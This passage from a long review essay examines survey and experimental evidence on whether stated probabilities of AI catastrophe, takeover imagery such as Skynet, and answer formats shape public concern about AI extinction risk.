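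A fall in estimates after reading 5% is therefore, if anything, evidence against probability neglect, because people who ignored the number would have had no reason to move their estimates towards it. But AI Impacts used only one number, so the poll cannot show how far estimates would have differed if some respondents had read 0.1% instead.

There are also good reasons not to rely on the ranking of the arguments. With eleven texts and 500 people, each text had only about 45 readers. One text was a dummy that argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and two of the real arguments did even worse than that at raising estimates. People who answered with a slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same position twice, so some of the apparent changes of mind were accidental.

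People's estimates were also easy to lower. In the first of the four polls, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. Estimates went up overall only in polls without the counterarguments. If a few lines of text can shift someone's p(doom) either way, that person may not have worked it out before being asked. The same commenter doubted that the typical American really expects a one-in-nine chance of extinction.

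### An audience near the top of the scale

The audience at the Harvard event in March 2026 had much stronger views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is by the event's two speakers. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people were in the room, and 89 of them answered surveys both before and after the event.

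The median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times.

The survey also asked participants whether they agreed with the CAIS statement, published by the Center for AI Safety in May 2023. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, a net gain of two people. Only six people had not agreed beforehand, so agreement could have risen by at most 7 points. The fact that it rose much less than the median estimate, which went up 20 points, therefore doesn't show that concern was insensitive to probability.

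The number of people who strongly agreed is a little more informative. It rose from 65 before the event to 76 afterwards, a clear net gain of 11 when only 24 people had room to move up. Testing whether priority follows probability would require knowing whether the 29 people who raised their estimates also came to care more about prevention. This scale is poorly suited to measuring that, because nearly three-quarters of the audience started at the top.

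*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 60% of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the topic raised their estimate of the risk, and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The two groups started from similar estimates, so the newcomers were not simply catching up with the experts. A stated probability might likewise change the general public's views more than those of people who have followed the debate, though ten experts are too few to conclude much from.

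None of this measures the effect of a stated probability, since everybody heard the same hour of argument and there was no comparison group. The survey was anonymous, but some people may still have reported higher estimates because they had just listened to a speaker who wanted them to.

### Estimates and support for regulation

Researchers have used larger surveys to test whether people who think AI is more dangerous are keener to restrain it. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. They measured perceived risk by averaging each person's agreement, from 1 to 7, with four statements. One was "AI is likely to cause human extinction", and the others were that robots and AIs may harm the respondent, people in the United States or future generations.

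Perceived risk had a correlation of 0.60 with support for slowing AI development and 0.64 with support for banning some advanced systems, which is strong for an opinion survey. The relationships weakened when Bullock and colleagues controlled for demographics, political views, exposure to AI, and trust in government, companies and the technology. With those controls, a one standard deviation increase in perceived risk was associated with an increase in support of 0.49 standard deviations for slowing development and 0.59 for bans.

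The survey doesn't show that telling people a higher probability would make them more supportive of regulation. For that to happen, the stated number has to change a person's own estimate, and the changed estimate has to change their support. The survey didn't test the first step, because nobody was given a number. It is evidence for the second only if perceived risk is what makes people want regulation, and the correlation between the two could have other causes. Someone who dislikes AI because it threatens their job may agree both that it is harmful and that governments should ban it. Someone who already favours a ban may call AI dangerous to justify it. In either case, raising their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% might not change their support.

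The measure also mixes likelihood with harm. Only the statement about extinction uses the word "likely", and people can agree with it without committing to a number. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) measured likelihood and impact separately, asking 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts to rate both for 18 scenarios, from biased algorithms to the collapse of civilisation. Both groups thought the existential scenarios less likely than economic or ethical harms such as loss of privacy, but worse if they happened.

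So people do not seem to assume that the most frightening outcomes are also the most likely. This does not rule out probability neglect, because a person can rate an outcome as unlikely and then ignore that rating when deciding how much to worry. Voters rated both likelihood and impact higher than experts did, and more of them wanted to slow AI down. Gruetzemacher and colleagues are right that these results are broadly consistent, but comparing two groups cannot show whether voters are more cautious because of likelihood, impact or something else about them.

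In a German survey, by contrast, concern about AI does not appear to follow perceived likelihood. *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* (Dolan, 2025) describes how Philipp Brauner and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University showed 1,100 people short descriptions of possible AI developments over the next ten years. Each person rated 15 of the 71 descriptions for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value. Perceived likelihood had little or no correlation with perceived risk or benefit. Risk and benefit together accounted for more than 96% of the variation in how positively people saw a scenario, and likelihood added nothing significant.

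The correlation near zero does not necessarily mean that people ignore probability. The scenarios differed in much more than likelihood. They ranged from AI that helps with everyday tasks to AI that makes life-and-death decisions, and there is no reason to expect the worse developments to be more likely. Participants may also have read the question about risk as asking how bad a development would be if it happened. If so, they had no reason to consider likelihood, and sensible answers would produce such a correlation.

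Bullock and colleagues compared people with one another, while Brauner's team found no correlation when it compared scenarios. Neither team varied only the probability of a single catastrophe.

In *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024) found that the median American put the chance of human extinction this century, from any cause, at 5%. People thought the chance would have to be around 30% for preventing extinction to become the very highest priority. They evidently believe that probability should matter, but they may be poor judges of how they would react if an expert told them 30%.

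A threshold like this can also make an attentive person look insensitive to probability. Suppose someone has a threshold of 30% for AI in particular, and a survey asks whether preventing an AI catastrophe should be the country's top priority. The person will say no at both 0.1% and 10%, even after considering each number. Their answers would change only if the survey included a probability above 30% or allowed answers between yes and no.

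### How the answer format changes the number

Another problem with correlations based on people's own estimates is that the estimates depend heavily on how the survey asks for them. The most extreme case comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute had specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) estimate the chance of various catastrophes by 2100. For comparison, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, first asking them for percentages.

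In a follow-up, people from the same sample completed the phrase "1 in X". Before answering, they saw ten example probabilities, including a 1-in-2 chance that a coin lands on tails, a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States.

| Median estimate by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", with examples | Ratio |
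|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction, any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

When answering in percentages, the typical graduate put the probability of extinction by AI between the superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the specialists' 3%. When using the other format, the typical graduate considered extinction by AI a third as likely as a given baby becoming president.

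The follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples, so it is unclear which mattered more. People mostly see percentages in forecasts of rain or elections, where figures below 5% are rare, and they see odds such as "1 in a million" when reading about lotteries. The format alone may therefore have affected how small an answer people gave. The examples may also have affected answers by reminding people how small a probability can be. To separate the two effects, researchers could give one group the same examples as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and another group the "1 in X" format with only everyday examples, such as the 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five.

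Although both medians were far lower in one format than in the other, the ratio between them hardly changed. The median for AI was two-fifths of the median for extinction from all causes in one format and half of it in the other. People may have a fairly stable sense of how AI compares with other threats to humanity without having any stable idea of how probable those threats are.

Smaller versions of the effect appear in the other surveys. In the AI Impacts poll, people who answered by pressing a button gave substantially lower estimates than those who used a slider or typed a number. AI Impacts suspects that the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. At Harvard, the ranges may have raised estimates instead. The lowest covered everything under 5%, and the middle one was 40–60%, labelled "roughly a coin flip". Anyone who was unsure and picked the middle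 range would have ended up at 50%, whereas the AI researchers whose median was 5% had typed in their own numbers. The Harvard audience was surely more worried than most people, but the list of answers may account for part of the gap.

If the same group of people can give an estimate of 2% or of 1 in 30 million, their worry is unlikely to be calculated from either number. It would be very surprising if they were 600,000 times less worried after giving the second answer. They probably have a general sense that extinction by AI is possible but unlikely, and turn it into whatever kind of number the survey uses. A researcher may tell people that the chance is 0.1% or 10%, then ask for their own estimate to check whether they believed it. An answer close to the stated probability may mean that they did, or only that they used it as a guide to what size of number to write down.

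### Telling small probabilities apart

Difficulty with small numbers can make people insensitive to probability even when they feel no fear. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told people the likelihood of a serious accident at a chemical plant to test whether they could tell safer plants from more dangerous ones. They also tried comparisons with familiar dangers such as fatal car accidents. They concluded that people need "fairly rich context information" to judge differences between low probabilities.

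Kunreuther and colleagues explain this by evaluability, an idea from Hsee, the co-author of the electric shock experiment, and his colleagues. A number is evaluable if a person who sees it by itself can tell whether it is large or small. Most people can do this with the price of a loaf of bread, but few can do it with an annual accident risk of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, both of which seem tiny. If one group rates the first risk and another group rates the second, their ratings may be the same. A person who sees both risks together can easily see that one is ten times the other.

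This is a problem for the four-group experiment on takeover imagery, in which each respondent reads only one stated probability. A single probability is hard to interpret without another to compare it with, so ratings may not vary with the stated probability even among people who see no pictures. Showing everyone both 0.1% and 10% would provide that comparison, but respondents would guess that they ought to give different answers. Most people who read about AI risk in the news see a single figure, so showing each respondent one probability is closer to real life.

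People should find a 10% chance easier to evaluate than a 0.1% chance, because ordinary weather forecasts include chances like 10%, while chances of one in a thousand rarely come up. Ratings of concern might therefore barely differ between 0.01% and 0.1% but rise noticeably by 10%. A survey that compared only very small chances would then find little difference in ratings, which researchers could easily mistake for neglect of probability.

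Kunreuther and colleagues recommend comparison scenarios with known probabilities, which "evoke people's own feelings of risk". They think feeling helps people use a probability, whereas Sunstein thinks it interferes. The two views are compatible because the feelings are about different things. A picture of Skynet makes the outcome feel dreadful whether its chance is 0.1% or 10%. Learning that a 1% chance is about as large as an American's lifetime risk of dying in a car accident gives people a feeling for how large 1% is.

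People may also respond alike to different small probabilities, such as 0.01% and 0.1%, without fearing either, because they treat both as zero. *High Stakes Decision Making* describes laboratory experiments in which participants could bid for insurance or a warranty against an unlikely loss. Many bid zero, apparently because they thought the chance was too small to matter. It also notes that many residents of places under consideration for a nuclear waste facility tend to dismiss the risk as negligible, even though nuclear waste is one of Sunstein's main examples of a danger that provokes outrage.

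Comparisons with familiar risks could help separate these explanations. If people who read that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.1% are just as worried as people who read 1%, a researcher could repeat the survey with a short scale beside each number, showing the chances of dying from lightning and in a car accident. The scale should make the 1% group more worried than the 0.1% group if the problem is evaluability, meaning that people can't tell how large the risk is from the number alone, but it should make little difference if they are too frightened to pay attention to probability.

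## Whether robot and takeover imagery changes judgments about AI

Researchers have shown people Skynet beside survey questions, called autonomous weapons "killer robots", reminded respondents of science fiction films and given them stories about victims of AI. None of these experiments varied a stated probability of catastrophe, so they can show whether such treatments change how concerned people are, but not whether they make people less sensitive to the probability.

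### Skynet beside a survey question

The most direct test of film imagery is *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed 1,936 adults from a nationally representative American panel in March 2020, long before the release of ChatGPT. Everyone read a short definition of AI and was then randomly assigned to read a "social progress" text, a "Pandora's box" text, both or neither. The first text said that AI could make life safer and better, and the second said that it would disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity".

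The study also randomly assigned people to see one of three sets of pictures or none. One set showed an Amazon Echo and the Siri logo, and another showed two real household robots. The third showed the Skynet logo, a Terminator and Ultron, the villain of a 2015 Avengers film. Combining the four texts with the four picture conditions produced sixteen groups of about 120 people each.

Respondents then said how strongly they supported or opposed developing AI, funding AI research with public money and banning AI altogether. Bingaman and colleagues reversed the scores for the question about a ban and averaged all three scores into an index from 0 (most opposed to AI) to 4 (most supportive).

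| Text | Average support for AI |
|---|---|
| Social progress | 2.59 |
| Both texts | 2.55 |
| No text | 2.50 |
| Pandora's box | 2.41 |

Only the gap of 0.18 points between the top and bottom rows was statistically significant, and it was small (d = 0.17). A warning about the end of humanity lowered support by 0.09 points compared with no text at all, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The pictures made no significant difference on average (p = 0.25).

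That last result is weaker than it sounds. The published analysis of variance attributes 3.42 units of variation to differences between the four picture groups. Even if all of this came from a gap between the 548 people who saw film AIs and the 461 who saw no pictures, the gap would be only about

√(3.42 × (1/548 + 1/461)) ≈ 0.12 points.

The margin of error on such a gap is about 0.11 points, so the film pictures could have changed support by as much as 0.23 points, which is more than the difference between the two texts. The experiment rules out a large overall effect of pictures on support for AI, but it does not show that pictures matter less than words.

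### When the picture matches the text

The effect of the pictures depended on the text beside them (p = 0.01). Support was highest (2.70) among people who read about social progress and saw Siri and the Echo, and lowest (2.22) among people who read the Pandora's box text and saw Skynet and Ultron. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people unsure what a picture implied about AI could interpret it more easily when the text had the same message.

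Comparing the highest and lowest of sixteen groups exaggerates the effect. With groups of this size, the two extremes would typically differ by about 0.3 points even if neither texts nor pictures had any influence. But the extremes here are also the two groups in which text and picture most clearly agreed, which would be a notable coincidence if chance alone explained the difference.

If the pattern is real, the film pictures seem to have made people more responsive to the wording, which fits poorly with the idea that frightening pictures stop people from taking in what they read. The film pictures barely changed average support, yet people who saw them with the warning averaged only 2.22, so people who saw them with one of the other three texts must have averaged around 2.6. Among people who saw the film pictures, the warning was therefore associated with support about 0.4 points lower than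 the other texts, compared with 0.14 points lower across the whole survey.

However, the wording "could spell the end of humanity" doesn't give a probability, since it is as true of a 0.1% chance as of a 10% chance. A frightening sentence may just add to the fear a frightening picture arouses. A person might respond strongly to that sentence and still ignore a stated probability.

The survey also did not measure fear, or concern about a catastrophe. Someone alarmed by Skynet may still support public funding for AI research, perhaps to prevent such a system. The definition that everyone read mentioned "computers being able to think for themselves", so even the group without pictures may have thought of film AIs. According to the University of Delaware's *Media Messages and U.S. Public Opinion about Artificial Intelligence*, which summarises the same survey, more than half of respondents worried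 that AI might eventually threaten the existence of the human race, but few of them wanted to ban it.

A similar survey could test for probability neglect by replacing the texts with stated probabilities, but 1,936 people might be too few. If the higher probability lowered support by 0.18 points without pictures, as much as the gap between the two original texts, and had no effect with pictures, the survey, split into four groups, would have a little under a 60% chance of detecting even this complete neglect.

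No one seems to have run a later experiment in which randomly chosen people saw pictures of an AI takeover, so it is unclear whether Skynet would affect people differently now that many use chatbots. Familiarity with chatbots could make the film version look sillier, or recent progress in AI could make it look more plausible.

### The "killer robots" label

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Critics have accused the campaign of scare tactics. In a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, described a test of that accusation.

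Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans through the polling company YouGov. Half answered a question about giving targeting decisions to "lethal robots", and the other half answered a drier question about weapons. A second question was about a campaign against either "killer robots" or "fully autonomous weapons". Most opposed the weapons, nearly 40% of them strongly, and most supported a campaign to ban them. The wording made almost no difference to either answer.

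Carpenter concluded that people fear such weapons because the weapons are frightening, whatever they are called. But with 500 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference in support is about 6 percentage points, so the label may have shifted opinion slightly. A reader of her post suggested that comic-book language might make the danger easier to dismiss. If the label amused some people and frightened others, their answers could have moved in opposite directions and left the average unchanged.

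The test is limited evidence about takeover imagery, because a two-word label is much less vivid than a film still, and autonomous weapons do not necessarily involve a takeover. It also did not include a stated probability. It does cast doubt on the assumption that any mention of killer robots will frighten the public.

### Reminding people of films they have seen

Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young then examined the influence of science fiction itself. They published the study in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018 and summarised it in the political science publication Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered these questions before giving their opinions on autonomous weapons, so the films were fresh in their minds, and the other half answered them afterwards.

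The reminder had no significant effect on the sample as a whole, and the "killer robots" label again made no difference. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the reminder increased opposition further only among the most devoted viewers. Young and Carpenter call this effect strong, but they give no figure for it in their summary.

The link between watching science fiction and opposing the weapons does not show that films changed anyone's mind, since people who already distrust machines may choose films in which machines go wrong. The reminder is better evidence because participants were randomly assigned to receive it. But its effect on fans is an interaction in a small part of a sample of 1,000, and experiments of that size tend to exaggerate the interactions they detect.

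Young and Carpenter also asked people to explain their views in their own words. Few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons for opposing the weapons. People do not always know what has influenced them, so their answers cannot rule out an effect of films. But together with the lack of an overall effect from the reminder, the answers suggest that most Americans who opposed autonomous weapons did not do so because they had been reminded of the Terminator.

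The study tested whether film memories change the level of opposition, but it didn't give participants a probability, so it couldn't test whether those memories interfere with how people use one. If the result for fans holds up, a future experiment should record how much science fiction each person watches, because a picture of Skynet may arouse much stronger feelings in someone who knows the films well than in someone who has never seen them.

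### Stories about one victim

Vivid stories have produced a clearer effect than labels or reminders. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment that Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis, with 1,794 participants from the United States, Britain and Australia. Each participant read one short story about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the use of AI to design chemical weapons. Each story had one version that followed a single victim and another that gave statistics on how many people the problem affected.

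Ward's team measured concern about AI risks before and after the reading. Concern rose after both versions. It was 0.06 points higher after the story about one victim than after the statistical version (p = 0.016), a small difference on any ordinary rating scale.

Participants also rated the single-victim stories as more vivid. One caption in the post gives the opposite result, but both the text and the estimates support this reading. The likely reason is that a reader can picture one person being harmed more easily than a number of people. The team then used a mediation analysis, which divides an effect into the part that passes through some measured step and the part that does not:

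total effect (0.06) = effect through vividness (0.04) + remaining effect (0.02).

The team also considered how controllable the risk seemed as a possible step, but it contributed almost nothing. The remaining 0.02 was not statistically significant, so they concluded that vividness fully explained the advantage of single-victim stories.

That conclusion is too strong. The 95% interval for the remaining effect runs from about −0.04 to 0.08. It includes zero, so all of the advantage may have had some other source. People read a randomly assigned story, but how vivid they found it was not random. If a story worried someone for another reason, such as sympathy for the victim, they may have rated it as more vivid afterwards.

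The experiment supports the idea that concrete detail increases concern, though on average only very slightly more than statistics do. It did not vary the probability of harm. Most of the stories came from news reports of past events, so readers had no uncertain outcome to weigh. The exception, a hypothetical story about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was also the most compelling.

A takeover is harder to present in this way because it has had no victims, so any victim has to be invented. A commenter on *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* doubted that the result applies to existential risk at all and thought very specific stories about it can backfire. A detailed account of how a machine seizes power gives readers more steps to find implausible. The nerve agent story suggests that an invented future can still be persuasive, but it described a weapon whose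 effects people already understand.

### Articles compared with single sentences

People's views of AI change more when they read a whole article. In an experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025, about 3,000 Americans read either a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits or the risks of AI, or only a definition. The articles covered subjects such as jobs, health care, education and public safety.

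Compared with the definition alone, the risk article lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, and the benefit article raised it by 0.24. The gap between the two articles was therefore 0.91 points, or 15% of the scale's range. In Bingaman and colleagues' survey, the gap between the two single-sentence texts was 4.5% of the range. The comparison is rough because the later experiment took place in May 2024, when people had heard much more about AI. Its report also gives the same two figures for a question on whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair may be a copying error.

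The experiment may also have overstated the effect of reading either article. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. They kept 1,330 people in the control group and fewer than 900 in each of the others. Impatient respondents may therefore have remained only in the control group, and they may have had different views about AI to begin with. Comparing the two article groups with each other avoids most of this problem, because the 30-second rule applied to both.

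The risk article also led people to rate federal regulation as more important, by 0.21 points, but this was much smaller than the drop in their support for AI. The benefit article did not make regulation seem less important. A message can therefore make people much more negative about a technology while changing their view of policy only a little.

Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) tested risk and progress framings of AI in an experiment with 862 people in Germany, who read a news-style article. The progress version produced more trust in AI. In University of Zurich experiments in the United States and Britain, headlines about catastrophe increased fear of catastrophic scenarios.

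None of these texts varied a stated probability, and most were not about a takeover. Their effects also do not imply that readers reacted irrationally. An article can contain reasons for worry, which Agar and Vilaça would call intrinsic causes, while a still from a Terminator film contains none, so it would be reasonable for the still to change people's opinions less.

### Why a picture beside a text may add little

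Research on war reporting suggests that pictures and texts may affect people differently. In *A Clearer Picture* (2015), Powell, Boomgaarden and colleagues showed 1,082 Americans news material about the conflict in the Central African Republic. Some pictures and articles emphasised suffering victims and an obligation to help, while others emphasised dangerous militants and the risk of getting involved. Each participant saw a picture, an article or both, and the picture and article sometimes had different emphases. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, their support for military intervention and their willingness to act, for instance by donating.

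| What varied | What people rated | Victims | Militants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture, shown alone | Support for intervention | 4.43 | 4.09 |
| Article, shown alone | Support for intervention | 4.66 | 4.57 |
| Article, with a picture | Support for intervention | 4.66 | 4.43 |
| Picture, with an article | Intention to donate | 2.92 | 2.60 |

The picture affected support for intervention when people saw it alone. When they saw it with an article, only the article affected their support, but the picture still affected how willing they were to donate, whichever article they read. Powell and colleagues think that an eye-catching picture draws attention to the article, and people then base their conclusions on the article, while the emotion the picture arouses prepares them to act.

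There is weaker evidence that a picture alone affects people more than an article alone does. Each group that read only an article had fewer than 60 members, about half as many as the groups that saw only a picture. The picture changed support by 0.34 points and the article by 0.09, but the standard error of that 0.25-point difference is about 0.27.

If the same pattern holds for AI, a picture of Skynet beside a text would do little to change people's opinions on AI policy but might make them more willing to sign a petition or give money. Bingaman and colleagues asked only about opinions, so they could have missed such an effect. A test of probability neglect should perhaps measure both opinions and willingness to act. People might adjust their support for a law when the stated probability changes, but donate the same amount at 0.1% and 10% because the picture upset them. Powell and colleagues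 did not vary a probability, so their results are no evidence either way.

Making a text look realistic usually has little effect. In *Is a Picture Worth 280 Characters?*, Harris and Lin-Greenberg (2024) ran three experiments in which some people saw a realistic graphic and others read the same information as plain text. The graphics imitated a presidential tweet, a leaked intelligence document and a newspaper article. The first two experiments had 1,511 participants, and the third had 1,793.

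People who saw the tweet were slightly more supportive of the president's handling of a crisis, but this effect was no longer significant when Harris and Lin-Greenberg repeated the experiment with 1,206 other people. The imitation intelligence document made people doubt its authenticity in both experiments. Most other answers were similar in both formats.

Harris and Lin-Greenberg's newspaper experiment has nearly the structure needed to test takeover imagery. It varied both the presentation format and the stated effectiveness of nuclear weapons compared with conventional ones, so they could check whether the format changed how people responded to the information about effectiveness. However, it did not vary the probability of a catastrophe, and a newspaper layout is unlikely to frighten readers. Their experiments suggest that researchers need not worry much about the mere presence of a graphic,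 but provide little evidence about the effect of a frightening image such as the Terminator.

Some pictures clearly arouse fear. *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* reports an experiment with 552 people in which such images increased a combined measure of fear, sadness, guilt and despair, with an estimated effect of 0.93 for highly realistic images and 0.38 for less realistic ones. People who felt more of these emotions were also more willing to make sacrifices for the climate. But realistic images can reduce support for climate action when people suspect that a computer made them.

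Nearly everyone knows that Skynet is fictional, so a still from a Terminator film may arouse less feeling than a believable picture of a disaster. If so, finding that people still consider the stated probability after seeing Terminator pictures would not show whether a realistic depiction of an AI catastrophe could make them ignore it. The climate experiment doesn't answer this question either, because it varied the realism of the images and not the probability of a disaster.

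### How often people see robots

In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues (2025) tested whether the press illustrates AI mainly with humanoid robots, as critics of takeover imagery often assume. They examined 818 images from 589 articles about AI, published in six German newspapers and magazines in 2019 and in the year beginning in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

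| | 2019 | 2022/23 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 150 | 668 |
| Humans, as a share of pictured objects | 44% | 45% |
| Robots, as a share of pictured objects | 16% | 7% |
| Computers, as a share of pictured objects | 9% | 13% |

Most of the humans were people the articles discussed, such as scientists and managers. An image could contain several objects, so the shares do not directly measure how many images included a robot. The 668 images from the later period contained 67 robots, so at most about a tenth of them showed one.

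After the release of ChatGPT, robots made up a smaller share of the newspaper coverage, but their number roughly doubled, from about 35 to 67, because the coverage grew so much. A regular reader may therefore have seen more robots than before. Nearly all the later robots were humanoid, though the count does not separate menacing ones from friendly ones. The study examined only newspaper content, so it did not measure how readers reacted, and it involved no stated probabilities.

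The six publications are all quality newspapers or news magazines, so the result may not apply to tabloids, television or social media. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues cite an automated analysis of online news about AI, which found that robots were the most common type of image and that their share grew between 2015 and 2019. They question its data quality because it did not list all the news outlets or fully explain how the software classified the images. At least in the German quality press, a reader of an article about AI is much more likely to see a person than a robot.

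### Imagining a takeover without expecting one

People can imagine an AI takeover without seeing one depicted in the news. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest who were not studying science or engineering, half of them in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. They asked the students to imagine very good and very bad futures with AI, however unlikely, and separately asked them what they actually expected to happen.

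The students found bad futures much easier to describe than good ones. Many mentioned *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, and about a third used a film title as shorthand for a whole scenario. They described good futures more vaguely, mentioning better health care or less dangerous work but giving few details of how people would live. Most of the students said they did not particularly like science fiction, so these images are familiar to many people who aren't fans of it.

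Yet the students did not usually treat the films as predictions, though they tended to think that milder versions of the problems could be real. This suggests that people can vividly imagine machines conquering humanity without thinking it likely, so those who bring up *The Terminator* may not expect its plot to come true. However, the sample was small, young and educated, and the students may have wanted to avoid sounding naive in front of a researcher.

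The interviewers did not give the students different probabilities, so the interviews cannot show whether the students' worry would depend on the image or the likelihood. In an experiment, researchers could ask people how easily they can picture a takeover and how likely they think it is. If worry depended mostly on how easily people could picture a takeover, and hardly changed when researchers raised the stated probability, that would be much better evidence that people neglect probability than the number who mention Skynet.

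## Whether abstract warnings of extinction are ignored

A warning without a picture or story that AI could cause human extinction may arouse too little feeling. Psychologists have described several ways this could happen, mostly in research on other subjects, such as genocide and climate change.

### Why a warning might leave people unmoved

According to Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's theory of psychological distance, people think about an event more abstractly when it is far off in time or place, happens to strangers or is hypothetical. The theory doesn't cover how much people care about such events. But in a 2002 study of gambling, Trope, Liberman and Michael Sagristano found that people gave more weight to the prize and less to the odds when a bet was in the distant future. If people treat disasters the same way, distance alone could weaken their response to a stated probability.

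In a 2007 essay on genocide, Paul Slovic argued that people become numb to very large numbers of victims. Such numbness to the size of a disaster could easily be mistaken for insensitivity to its probability. Suppose someone's concern is their feeling about the outcome multiplied by a weight for its probability, and that without numbness they would rate it 20 points at a stated probability of 0.1% and 50 points at 10%. If numbness cuts the feeling to a fifth, the ratings become 4 and 10. The difference shrinks from 30 points to 6, although the person is still two and a half times as concerned at the higher probability.

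Elke Weber argued in 2006 that global warming did not yet scare people because alarm comes mainly from experience, and most people knew the risk only from descriptions and statistics. Everyone knows the risk of an AI takeover only in this way. However, people who feel little alarm about a risk don't necessarily give it too little weight in their decisions. In laboratory experiments that Weber and colleagues published in 2004, people choosing between gambles gave rare outcomes too much weight when they read the odds, and too little when they learned them by trial and error.

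People may also treat small chances as zero, as the bidders who offered nothing for insurance apparently did. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky observed in 1979 that people either ignore very unlikely events or give them too much weight. Someone who ignores anything below 1% would react to a 10% chance of catastrophe but not to a 0.1% chance, so ignoring small chances increases the difference between reactions to the two.

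*From Catastrophic to Concrete* adds three barriers, which its authors take from research on other subjects and admit they have not tested for AI:

- People defend themselves against reminders of death by playing them down or rejecting them.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a rapid improvement in AI seems unrealistic to them.
- People remember information better when they can connect it to themselves, which is hard to do with a takeover.

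The first of these is really a case of fear rather than abstraction, because people who push the thought of death away do so out of fear. This makes it harder to treat low concern as a sign of abstraction and high concern as a sign of fear, since frightened people who avoid the subject could report low concern too. A vivid picture might make them avoid it more. Misjudging exponential growth would make people think a catastrophe less likely, which is different from ignoring its likelihood. The research on relating information to oneself is mainly about memory, so it doesn't show that people discount a danger they can't relate to.

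### Ignoring, disbelieving and ranking lower

People who decline to make AI extinction a priority may be ignoring the risk, may not believe in it, or may simply think other problems matter more. These invented respondents would probably all refuse to put AI alongside nuclear war:

| | Own estimate of extinction by AI | Concern about AI (0–100) | Concern about nuclear war (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
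| Ignores the risk | 5% | 5 | 80 |
| Disbelieves it | 0% | 5 | 80 |
| Ranks it lower | 5% | 50 | 80 |

Only the first person shows a sign of neglect, and even that person might not worry easily. The second person's beliefs give them no reason to be concerned. If new evidence persuaded them that the chance was 5%, their concern might rise to 50. No one could tell these people apart from a survey that asked only about priorities.

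AI does not seem to be the first thing people think of when they are asked about extinction. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, asked British respondents to name, without prompting, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. It estimated that 9% of British adults would mention AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% for pandemics. But because the question asked for only the three most likely causes, people who left AI out may have considered it and judged it less likely than the three they named.

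### Why some people reject the CAIS statement

In an earlier survey, the same organisation asked 1,101 Americans recruited online whether they agreed with the CAIS statement, and why or why not. Researchers then sorted the reasons given by the 342 people who disagreed. Each person could give several reasons.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities are more important | 36% |
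| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |

The 23.4% who rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction were about 80 people, or 7% of everyone in the survey. That figure may understate how many Americans hold this view, because others may have held it without giving it as their reason. When the organisation asked for a probability in another survey, 13% of people said the chance of extinction from AI was literally zero.

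People who reject the idea that AI will cause extinction are judging how likely it is, as are those who trust humans to stay in control or doubt what AI can do. The comparison with science fiction is mostly a judgment about likelihood too. Including two people who pointed out that AI has no physical body, at most 41% of those who disagreed gave these reasons, or fewer if some gave more than one. Some of them seem to have been mistaken about the technology, for example in thinking that AI can't do anything without human instruction. But people whose estimates are wrong may still respond properly to probability.

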